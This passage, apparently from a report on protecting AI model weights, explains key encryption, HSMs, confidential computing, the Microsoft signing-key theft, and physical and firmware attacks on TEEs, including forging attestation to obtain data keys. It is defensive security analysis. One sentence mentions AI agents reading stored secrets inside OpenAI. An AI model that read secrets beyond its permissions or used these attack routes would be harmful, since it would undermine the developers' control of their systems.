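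2. The server encrypts the weights with the readable data key. The most common method, AES-GCM, can handle about 69 gigabytes in one pass, so a 2-terabyte file needs at least 30 pieces. Each piece gets a tag that reveals any later change.
3. The server erases the readable data key and stores the encrypted one beside the encrypted weights. Someone who copies both still cannot read the weights.
4. Later, a server that has to run the model fetches both files. It sends the encrypted data key to the key service, the software in front of the HSM, along with proof of its own identity.
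5. The key service checks whether this server may have this key, and records the request. It can also demand attestation of the server's software or approval from several people.
6. The HSM decrypts the data key internally, and the key service sends it to the server over an encrypted connection.
7. The server decrypts the weights, loads them into the memory of its AI chips and erases the data key.

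The HSM never handles the weights, because it is built for small pieces of data. Amazon's key management service, for instance, accepts at most 4 kilobytes in each encryption request, so a 2-terabyte file would take about 490 million requests. An ordinary server processor has special instructions for encryption and can encrypt the same file in minutes.

Two keys also make maintenance easier. To replace the master key, the developer only has to re-encrypt the data keys, which are 32 bytes each. It can give every copy of the weights its own data key, so that a leaked key opens just one copy. It can also destroy a data key to make every file encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. Replacing the master key does not change the data keys, so if a data key leaks, the developer has to re-encrypt the whole file with a new one. This does not protect any copy of the old file that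 a thief has already taken.

### Where the protection ends

Encryption keeps stored weights unreadable to anyone who reaches only the storage, whether through a stolen drive, a misconfigured cloud folder or a dishonest storage administrator. This matters because RAND's experts rated less secure copies an easy target for states. A researcher who saves a decrypted copy for convenience removes this protection, which is why RAND's SL2 benchmark also requires developers either to prevent untracked copies or to search for them regularly.

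Encryption protects the weights only until step 7. The server then holds them in readable form in memory for as long as it serves the model, which may be weeks. An attacker with full control of that server can copy them without using the HSM, even if the data key has been erased.

An attacker may not need to break into a server that is running the model. Making a key non-exportable prevents anyone from copying it, but not from using it. Anyone who can impersonate an authorised server can send the encrypted data key to the HSM and get the readable one back, because the module cannot distinguish the false request from a real one. The encryption is therefore only as strong as the check on where the request came from. If servers prove their identity with a password stored in a file, a thief who steals a server's drive gets the password too. An attacker trying to impersonate a server would look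 for stored secrets like those the AI agents read inside OpenAI in July 2026.

Logs of key requests offer limited help. A thousand servers that each restart once a week generate a thousand legitimate requests a week, so one false request would be easy to miss. A false request for the key to a copy kept only as a backup would stand out more, because nobody should be requesting that key.

Existing HSMs cannot store the weights and run the model internally, which would otherwise be the obvious remedy. They hold keys and small programs, not hundreds of gigabytes, and Gekker and colleagues describe their chips as relatively simple ones for cryptography. A large model needs AI accelerators with very fast memory.

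### Keys that nobody can recover

Most companies keep a way to recover lost keys, such as a spare copy in a safe or an administrator who can reset access. An attacker can use the same route, and it may be less well guarded than the HSM. RAND therefore includes in its SL5 benchmark an "irrecoverable key policy", which forbids alternative means of access and systems for retrieving keys. If a key is lost under this policy, nobody can recover it, including the developer.

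The rule can be interpreted more or less strictly. IANA's encrypted backups, which five of seven volunteers can unlock, appear to be the kind of retrieval system it forbids. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids a second HSM that holds the same master key at another site. The second HSM would protect against a fire or a broken module, but it would also add another place where the key could be stolen.

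If a key is lost while servers are still running the model, the developer can copy the weights from their memory and encrypt them with a new key, provided its own security rules allow this. If no decrypted copy is left, the developer has to pay for the whole training run again. Developers also regularly save the state of a training run so that they can resume after a crash, and losing the key to those files just before a crash would wipe out months of computing. A saboteur could destroy the keys without stealing anything, by setting off the tamper sensors in every module.

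Such losses have happened on a smaller scale. The programmer Stefan Thomas kept the keys to 7,002 bitcoins on an IronKey, a USB drive that permanently locks its contents after ten wrong passwords, and then lost the paper with the password. By 2021 the coins were worth more than $200 million and he had two guesses left. In 2023 the company Unciphered showed the magazine Wired that it could bypass the guess limit on that type of drive, which was validated to FIPS 140-2 level 3. A developer that accepts the risk of losing its keys permanently may therefore still find that a well-equipped thief can recover them.

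### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

The best-documented recent theft of a valuable key was at Microsoft. When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a digitally signed pass that the mail server accepts as proof of who the user is. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens for other people. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, forged tokens with a key dating from 2016.

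The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, gives the fullest account in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that the group had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

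Several failures allowed one old key to do this much damage. Microsoft replaced the signing keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and only occasionally. It stopped altogether in 2021, after the manual process was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key that March but put this off, and it had no automatic alert to warn staff about old keys that were still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too.

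The State Department discovered the theft before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own rule for spotting unusual mailbox access, and it reported the activity in June. Microsoft then cancelled the key and almost immediately saw the group turn to phishing to get back in. A developer could not end a theft of weights by cancelling a key.

Nobody has established how the group obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when it was created and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the group had probably found the key in a copy of a system's memory, saved when the system crashed in April 2021. By this account, staff had moved the file to a less protected network, where the group later reached it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft soon realised it had never found such a file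 containing the key. It told the board in November but did not correct its public account until March 2024. The board considered the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

Copying a key leaves the original in place, and Microsoft lacked the logs to reconstruct what had happened. That uncertainty is as relevant to AI developers as the theft itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log every access to such keys and keep the logs for the key's active life plus at least two years. It also recommended changing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, and limiting each key to a single customer. For weights, the equivalent of the single-customer limit would be a separate data key for every copy.

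The board advised storing keys in isolated systems, with dedicated HSMs where feasible. It conceded that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales, since a large identity system has to sign tokens constantly. This limit hardly applies to weights, because a server needs the data key only when it loads the model. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had moved its token-signing keys into an HSM service that changes them automatically, so even identity systems can overcome the scale problem.

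An HSM would have made the 2016 key much harder to copy, but it would not have ruled out the attack. An intruder in control of the signing system could have asked the module to sign false tokens, just as an intruder on an authorised server can ask for a data key. But the intruder would have had to stay inside Microsoft's systems and leave a trail of requests, whereas Storm-0558 could make tokens on its own computers.

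### Flaws in the modules themselves

Researchers have also extracted keys from HSMs and similar devices, in several cases without opening the casing. In 2001 Richard Clayton and Mike Bond of Cambridge University obtained a key from the IBM 4758, a module whose hardware had the highest security validation then available. They sent permitted commands in a combination the designers had not foreseen. The attack needed the privileges of one insider, about 20 minutes with the module and roughly two days of calculation on a $995 circuit board. The validation didn't cover the banking software that accepted those commands, and IBM later fixed the software.

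In 2003 Jolyon Clulow described a more general weakness in PKCS #11, a set of commands that many manufacturers use. One command exports a key in encrypted form so that another module can import it, and another decrypts data. Each is harmless alone, but if the same key may do both jobs, an attacker can make the module decrypt the exported key and return it in readable form. In 2010 Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues built a tool that searched automatically for such combinations, and it extracted keys from several commercial security tokens. The remedy is to forbid any key from doing both jobs, but an operator can still get this wrong when setting up the module.

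HSM firmware can also have security flaws. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, who worked for the hardware-wallet company Ledger, showed that they could take full control of a major manufacturer's HSM without logging in, read out all its secrets and install altered firmware that would have given them lasting access. The manufacturer issued a fix. Customers that need validated equipment may have to wait before installing such fixes, because a validation applies to a particular firmware version.

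An intelligence service would not publish the flaws it found, as these researchers did, so published flaws show that an attacker could realistically get in through the command interface, but not how many flaws remain. A developer could apply the SL5 standard's rule for network encryption and use two HSMs from different manufacturers, encrypting each data key with a master key in one and then again with a master key in the other. An attacker would then need a flaw in both HSMs, but could still get the weights by compromising a single server with permission to use them.

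### A module that could run the model

The server that decrypts the weights is the weak point, so RAND suggested in 2024 developing devices like HSMs with an interface designed for machine learning. Gekker and colleagues have developed this idea further as the "secure weight module" (SWM), which would store a model's weights and do all its calculations inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Prompts would go in and answers would come out, but the unencrypted weights would never be in an ordinary server's memory.

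In Gekker and colleagues' design, the chip can perform only the operations that inference requires. It has no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. One part of the memory holds the weights, which the developer can write only once, and the other holds prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits connect the two parts so that weight data cannot pass into the part from which answers leave. A separate monitor continuously checks that the chip performs only valid operations and raises a fault if it does not. The researchers hope the device would be simple enough to verify formally, which they think is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

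Memory is the first engineering problem. The proposal describes memory on the chip itself, which is harder to tap than memory in separate components beside the processor, but much scarcer. Even Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, has only 44 gigabytes, so a half-terabyte model (a trillion weights at 4 bits each) would need twelve of them. The links between the chips would then have to lie inside the tamper-resistant shell or carry encrypted data. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of main memory, but in separate components. Two B300s could hold the same model and leave 76 gigabytes for users' conversations, while a version with 16 bits per weight would need seven.

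A secure module also has to be nearly as fast as existing chips, which makes the problem harder. A model that uses all half a terabyte of its weights for every token must read 25 terabytes a second to write 50 tokens a second for a single user, and two B300s can read only about 16. Existing chips are still fast enough for practical use, because a mixture-of-experts model reads only part of its weights for each token and a server can answer many users with one reading. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10 per cent loss of performance for the secure module, and expect the chip's design to matter more than the added security.

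The chips also have to stay cool. Two B300s can use 2.8 kilowatts, while a typical HSM card uses a few tens of watts and can sit in a sealed shell. Coolant pipes need openings, and an attacker could try to get a probe through them.

The interface may be the hardest part to secure. Decades of research in cryptography support the claim that an HSM can encrypt any number of messages without revealing its key. No comparable theory exists for language models, and every answer a model gives carries some information about its weights. Gekker and colleagues propose several restrictions, such as returning only the few most likely tokens instead of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. None of these would prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, and Gekker and colleagues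 call this an open problem.

Engineers would also need to be able to fix faults in an SWM's firmware without creating a way to access the weights, and someone would have to hold the keys that prove a module is genuine. In today's confidential computing, the chip manufacturer normally holds such keys, but a developer or government may not want to trust it with that role.

In the workshop behind the agenda, 14 experts rated possible projects for importance, and the module came eighth. It scored badly on cost-effectiveness, which was calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and the number of existing projects. Its score was 0.03, against 2.29 for a public library of security guidance. Confidential computing came fourth for importance but scored even lower on cost-effectiveness, at 0.02, so the module's low score is not a reason to prefer confidential computing. With so few experts,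 small differences in rank mean little. Sella Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and is a senior author of the 2026 agenda, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements.

Gekker and colleagues do not describe a working prototype. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against state attackers, and think a complete module is probably several years from production. Until then, developers have to decrypt their weights into the memory of commercially available AI chips.

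## Protecting weights while chips are using them

Weights can stay encrypted in storage, but a chip needs the decrypted numbers to run the model because ordinary encryption does not preserve arithmetic. If it turns 3 and 5 into two random-looking strings, multiplying those strings does not produce anything that decrypts to 15.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. However, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the speed and scale that AI models need. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential computing is meant to keep that place small and closed.

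Even the operating system cannot read the memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware switches off the debugging tools that would show what the program inside is doing. Designers assume an attacker already controls the rest of the machine, the network and the storage.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide a developer's weights from the cloud company that runs the machines, and it can hide users' questions from both companies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as separate goals. A "confidential" AI service may keep its customers' questions private without protecting the weights.

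### A session from start to finish

In their reference design, the developer first encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. It also gives a key service the hash of the only program that may decrypt them. A session then goes as follows:

1. The server loads this program into a TEE, and the hardware calculates hashes of the program and of the software that started the machine. The developer has to trust the hardware to do this correctly.
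2. The program generates a fresh pair of keys inside the TEE. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the hashes and the public half of the pair. The developer has to trust that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key, since a thief could use it to forge the document.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list. The developer has to trust the checking software and everyone who can change the list.
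4. If everything matches, the key service recovers the data key for the weights, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back. The developer has to trust the key service completely, because it could decrypt the weights itself.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads the model, usually onto a separate AI chip. The developer has to trust the program not to leak the weights, and the chip and its connection to be as well protected as the processor.
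6. The user's device checks an attestation document too, then encrypts the question so that only the program can read it. The program encrypts the model's answer before it leaves the TEE, and the server's ordinary software passes on data it cannot read. The user has to trust the program not to keep or leak the conversation.

The fresh key pair in step 2 protects against copied attestation documents. An intruder could send a copy of a genuine document to the key service, but could not read the reply without the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

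With this design, the developer no longer has to trust the server's administrators, but relies more on the chip manufacturer, the key service and a single program.

### The program and the key service

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A flaw in how the program reads input could let an attacker run code inside the TEE, with full access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the program to include as little third-party software as possible. It should also contain no secrets, because anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. It only loads and runs whatever model it receives, so one version can serve many models and seldom needs to change.

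The developer, the cloud company and the users may all want to read the program's source code. They also need to know that the running program came from that code, because a party that builds it alone could add a hidden function. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical.

An old version of the program remains a risk if the developer fixes a flaw in a new version but forgets to remove the old one from the key service's list of approved programs. An attacker can then start the old version, pass the attestation check without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the weights are loaded.

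The developer can put the key service in one of three places. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the list and request the key. Running the service on the developer's machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in memory, where a power cut would destroy it.

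The developer of a particularly risky model can also connect the key service only while a server is loading the model, so that requests for the key at any other time fail.

These measures protect the weights only after the developer has encrypted them. A model trained on ordinary servers remains there in readable form. The developer can destroy that copy once the encrypted one is ready, or train the model in a TEE from the start, an option that Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention but do not describe in detail.

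Their paper describes a design and does not report tests of a working system. Its support for confidential computing is also not independent of RAND's, because Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, as the company notes. He also worked on the 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues, which lists confidential computing as a priority too.

### What current chips protect

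Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. All three encrypt the memory they protect. Intel's white paper *Confidential Computing* suggests running small models on such processors alone.

Frontier models run on AI accelerators, so the protected area has to include them too. Guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry body, treats any device that handles decrypted data as something users have to trust. A program may send such data only to an accelerator that has its own TEE and has proved its identity.

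The weights can reach the accelerator in two ways. The processor's TEE can decrypt them and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, in which case a flaw in either device exposes them. Intel's TDX Connect supports this method with a secure channel to accelerators from any manufacturer. Alternatively, the key service can release the key only to the accelerator, so the processor passes on a file it cannot read. This is safer, but the accelerator has to handle attestation and decryption itself.

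Nvidia has offered confidential computing since its H100 chip. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that chips of the H100 and later Blackwell generations encrypt data on its way from the processor, but keep it readable in the accelerator's memory. Access controls stop unauthorised software from reading this memory, but someone who got past them with a hardware probe could still copy the weights. Encrypting the memory as well would slow the chip down, because the chip reads the weights from it for every token.

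A large model is spread over several accelerators, and the links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design. Jain and colleagues report that Nvidia encrypts its NVLink connections within a protected group of chips in both generations, although Nvidia has advertised this as new in Blackwell. The largest such group is a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with about 20 terabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model fits in one rack, so it can answer questions without leaving the protected group. Large training runs need many racks, and Nvidia's protection does not cover the InfiniBand or Ethernet networks between them. The developer has to encrypt that traffic separately, and a single machine without a TEE leaves a gap in the protection.

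Support for confidential computing also varies between manufacturers. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia designs it into every component of its rack, while AMD emphasises open standards for the links in its Helios rack. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, says Google's TPU chips do not support confidential computing yet. It also points out that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on. A developer could keep its most sensitive model on the best-protected chips, but would then have less computing power to run it.

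### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows an accelerator mainly when data moves to or from the processor, because the data is encrypted for the transfer. Once the weights are in its memory, the accelerator calculates at close to normal speed.

Measurements on the H100 are consistent with this explanation. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested models that fit in the chip's memory, while Tan and colleagues (2024) tested larger workloads that had to keep moving data in and out.

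| Model | Measured by | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zhu and colleagues | About 7 per cent |
| Phi-3-14B | Zhu and colleagues | About 5 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight | Zhu and colleagues | None measurable |
| OPT-30B | Tan and colleagues | Up to 53 per cent |
| OPT-66B | Tan and colleagues | Up to 88 per cent |

Tan and colleagues then reduced the loss to under 20 per cent by predicting which data the chip would need next and encrypting it in advance. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the chip handled more text at once. When they ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors, throughput fell by less than 10 per cent and delays grew by up to 20 per cent.

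Jain and colleagues put the general overhead at 10 to 20 per cent and cite the Chrapek study as one of two sources, but that study's H100 figures are lower. A few per cent is a better estimate for a model that fits in memory. None of these measurements covers a frontier model spread over dozens of chips, where encrypting the links between them could add to the overhead.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

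In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the processors' TEEs. Each involved placing a small device between a server's processor and its memory modules, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine. *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, a summary by the security firm Hacken, stresses that the first two attacks exploit the way the processor encrypts its memory and do not depend on software bugs.

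| Attack | Researchers from | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | DDR4 | About $50 | Protected SGX memory, which the attacker could read and change |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, some of them attestation keys |

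*TEE.fail* is the most important of the three for AI because it works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. SC Media traces the attack to the "deterministic" encryption that Intel and AMD use, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted output, so someone watching the traffic can spot repetitions and learn from them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that counted as trustworthy.

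Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing the contents of one server's memory, because the thief can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical hashes, and it still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. SecurityWeek reports that such keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, since an attacker can run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear protected.

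In the session described earlier, a forged document would pass the check in step 3, and the key service would send the data key to a computer that the attacker controls. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, the attacker could do this without entering the developer's building, by buying a server, extracting its attestation key and copying the expected hashes into a forged document. The developer can prevent this by registering every processor it owns and having the key service refuse all others. The attacker would then have to get past the data centre's guards and alarms to tamper with a registered machine, and would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

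The manufacturers do not plan to fix these weaknesses. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent attacks that use a device on the memory connection, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. According to the forum post, Intel cannot correct the encryption by updating existing processors, and AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no new firmware.

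This position is reasonable for a developer that runs its own guarded data centre. It is less reassuring for one that rents machines, because the cloud company's technicians have the access the attack needs, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust them. RAND also wants TEEs at SL4 and SL5 to protect against physical attacks, a requirement these processors do not meet. RAND gives its weakest class of attacker a budget of $1,000, though such an attacker would normally lack the skill and the access.

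The researchers did not read weights out of an Nvidia accelerator's memory. That memory is unencrypted, but it sits in the same package as the chip, where attaching a device is much harder than at a socket on a circuit board.

Some attacks do not require physical access. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), which defeated part of AMD's SEV-SNP protection with software alone, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted a model's weights by analysing patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which could let an attacker load a malicious update. Manufacturers can often correct such flaws with updates, so the key service should also refuse machines that have not installed them.

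### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the server it is plugged into. In weight enclaves, their standard requires accelerators that:

- have an identity built in during manufacture, and storage for keys that the server cannot read
- prove their identity and software to a remote party, and to one another, without relying on the server
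- control access to their own memory, so that the server cannot override a refusal even with full privileges
- encrypt everything they send to other accelerators
- run only signed firmware and signed code
- resist and detect tampering wherever data is readable, including in the circuits that do the calculations.

An accelerator must block the server's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting its results before restoring that access. Otherwise, the server could briefly read the weights.

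Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial accelerators do not yet meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checking depend on a TEE in the server's processor, so the accelerator is only as trustworthy as that processor. TEE.fail shows that this dependence is a practical problem. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, but an SL5 attacker may have bribed a technician or intercepted a delivery.

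Developers cannot add most of these features to a finished chip, so they have to negotiate them with manufacturers during design, years before delivery. The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach its standard by 2028 or 2029, but it lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available by then.

When the chips arrive, the developer should test a sample to confirm that the memory isolation works, the attestations are valid and the chips reject unsigned code. Testing a sample may miss a backdoor in only a few chips. The standard therefore also asks manufacturers to protect chip design and production, since a change made in the factory could bypass every other safeguard.

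### Harmless operations in a harmful order

A server normally runs a model on an accelerator by sending it a long series of small operations rather than one whole program. These operations include multiplying two tables of numbers, copying a block of memory and encrypting a result. The developer can check and sign each operation, but the server controls their order and which data each one uses.

Thiergart and colleagues worry that a compromised server could combine permitted operations to get the weights out. One operation, for example, might copy some weights to where answers normally go, and the next would send them out as an answer, all with valid signatures. Clulow found the same kind of weakness in the commands of HSMs. An AI accelerator has many more operations than an HSM, so there are more combinations to rule out.

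They consider two remedies promising:

- The accelerator's firmware can check that operations arrive in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, does this and also removes the server's processor from the list of things to trust. The manufacturer has to build it in.
- The developer can fuse many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. It does not need the manufacturer's help, but it has to write and check much more complicated code.

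Both methods suit a service that answers questions, because it repeats nearly the same calculations for every token. The calculations in training and interpretability research vary more, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether either method is practical for them. If both methods failed, a thief would still have to get the weights past the enclave's output-rate limit.

### Scrambling the memory layout

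Many developers run models on machines without confidential computing. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make a raw copy of an accelerator's memory hard to use. Their assumptions are almost the opposite of those behind a TEE, because they trust the server that runs the model, including its operating system and drivers. They assume the attack comes from outside the server, perhaps from another customer's machine on the same network, another accelerator on the same links, or a device someone has attached to the connection between the processor and the accelerator. The attacker can copy raw data but does not know which part of the model each piece belongs to.

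Normally, that is easy to work out. AI software loads a model's layers in order and places each one in a long, unbroken stretch of memory, so the copied data largely reveals the model's structure. CloakLM removes these clues in three ways:

1. It fills the connection between processor and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows down a thief who is copying through it.
2. It loads the layers in a random order.
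3. It scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory in pages of 2 megabytes, and can reshuffle them while the model is in use.

The accelerator keeps a table of where each page is, so the model runs as before.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S chips with Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and two Qwen 3 models (14 and 30 billion). In two of the models, CloakLM cut the share of address ranges they examined that corresponded to unbroken stretches of physical memory from more than 90 per cent to below 3 per cent. They then imitated a known attack by copying the memory and trying different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it.

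The evaluation of CloakLM also simulated an attacker who records the traffic to the accelerator while the model loads. Without CloakLM, the stolen copy of a small image classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time. Loading the layers in random order reduced this to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The test used recorded transfers rather than a real listening device, and the model was far smaller than any language model.

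In tests, CloakLM did not slow ordinary use as long as it reshuffled the memory no more than about once every thousand steps. Each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. The meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per billion weights and increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At eight minutes per 48 gigabytes, a thief could still copy a half-terabyte model in under an hour and a half.

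The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to put the pieces back together. Even 64 megabytes consists of 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10^35 ways, so trying every order is hopeless. A thief could instead look for pages whose contents seem to belong together, but the researchers did not test this. They aim to make rebuilding a model cost more than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed attempts is weak evidence that they have succeeded, because a thief with a complete copy of the memory can work on it for years.

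Jain and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers may find a way round CloakLM, and they exclude anyone who can read the table of page locations from the attackers they consider. That exclusion may be hard to maintain because Nvidia's accelerators usually keep this table in the same memory as the weights, so a thief who copied the whole memory might get the table too.

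## Requiring several people to approve a copy or transfer

Developers sometimes have to copy their weights, for instance to open a new data centre. An authorised copy can leak too, as happened with Llama and the Mistral model.

At SL3, RAND therefore wants separate permission for every copy of the full weights. Several people have to approve it, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, which must all stay under the developer's access controls, and the system records the event. RAND also limits how many people may have each of the riskier kinds of access:

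| Kind of access | Most people allowed at SL3 |
|---|---|
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |
| Running any code on the weights, on an isolated network | 50 |
| Running any code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |

These limits do not apply to people who only send the model questions. Everyone with access, including the 20, has to renew their permission periodically.

### From request to receipt

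RAND and the SL5 standard specify only some of the steps in an export. The sequence below fills the gaps with ordinary practice for handling valuable keys. It follows a developer sending a 2-terabyte model to its second data centre.

1. An engineer files a request that states which version of the model has to go where, why, in how many copies and until what date.
2. Security staff check that the destination is as well protected as the origin, and ask whether a narrower kind of access would do. Under RAND's SL3 rules, no sensitive action can run before such a review.
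3. The approvers read the request, and each signs its hash with a personal hardware key. If anyone later changes the destination or the number of copies, the signatures no longer match.
4. An export program checks the signatures, makes the permitted number of copies and refuses to make more. It encrypts each copy with its own data key.
5. The program encrypts each data key for a single recipient, the HSM at the destination. The courier cannot read the weights, and neither can the engineer who asked for them.
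6. Two people carry the drive in a tamper-evident bag, because the file is too large for a network with an output-rate limit.
7. Staff at the destination inspect the bag, compare the file's hash with the sender's and confirm its arrival over a separate channel. Only then does the sender release the encrypted data key.
8. The system logs every step and adds the copy to a register. At SL4, RAND wants a data diode to carry such logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder cannot rewrite them.
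9. Staff wipe the drive straight away. On the date in the request, they delete the copy and destroy its key, unless the approvers have agreed to an extension.

Holding back the decryption key until the drive arrives takes little effort, and it prevents anyone who steals the drive on the way from reading the file.

Deletion is the least reliable step because even if a log proves that somebody ran the delete command, another copy may have been made first. The check on the destination in step 2 therefore matters more than any promise to delete.

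### Policy, software and cryptography

A developer can enforce the approval rule in three ways, which differ in who can get around them.

If only a written policy requires approval, staff can still copy the weights without approval, so the policy works only if they are honest and careful. RAND recommends that developers enforce their security policies in code wherever they can.

With software enforcement, the server makes a copy only after the approvals are recorded. Anthropic recommended this kind of two-party control in *Frontier Model Security*. No employee would have standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic later applied a two-person rule to its own weights. The weakness of any such system is that its administrator can often change the rule or the record of approvals.

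Cryptographic enforcement removes that possibility for encrypted copies. The developer splits the decryption key among several custodians so that nobody, including an administrator with full control of the server, can decrypt the file unless enough custodians take part. However, splitting the key doesn't protect weights that a server has already decrypted to run the model. It also doesn't establish whether an export is justified, so the developer still needs a policy and people who apply it.

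### Splitting a key among custodians

The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and each custodian gets a different point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to work out the line and recover the secret, because one point isn't enough to determine it.

The calculation uses remainders. "Modulo 17" means dividing by 17 and keeping what is left over, so 21 becomes 4. Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line

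**f(x) = 11 + 5x (modulo 17)**

The shares are:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

Custodians 1 and 2 recover the secret by following the line back to zero:

**f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 2·16 − 4 = 28, which becomes 11**

Custodians 2 and 3 get the same answer from 3·4 − 2·9 = −6, because adding 17 to −6 gives 11.

One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. The custodian holding 16 can try every secret from 0 to 16, and each one fits exactly one slope. Since the slope was chosen at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Cutting a key into pieces would be less secure, because each piece would reveal part of it.

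To require three custodians instead of two, the computer uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2^256 in place of 17, but the method is the same.

The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret, for example when one of them leaves the company. They add a random line that passes through zero, such as 3x. The shares become 2, 10 and 1, and 2·2 − 10 still gives 11. If the former custodian 1 combines the old share of 16 with custodian 2's new one, they get 2·16 − 10 = 22, which becomes 5 instead of 11. The remaining custodians have to delete their old shares, because any two of those still reveal the secret.

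The computer that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, which malware could then steal. One solution is to combine the shares inside an HSM. Another is threshold cryptography, in which each custodian's device does part of the decryption with its own share and the complete key never exists anywhere.

### The odds of a quorum failing

Suppose there are seven custodians, three of whom have to agree, and a 2 per cent chance that an attacker controls any one of them. If these chances are independent, the attacker controls three or more with probability

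**1 − 0.98⁷ − 7 × 0.02 × 0.98⁶ − 21 × 0.02² × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.00026**

or 0.026 per cent, about 1 in 3,800. A single custodian would fail 1 time in 50. Requiring more approvals makes theft harder but also makes it more likely that a legitimate export has to wait. The last column of the table assumes that each custodian is out of reach 10 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed, out of seven | Attacker controls enough custodians | Too few custodians within reach |
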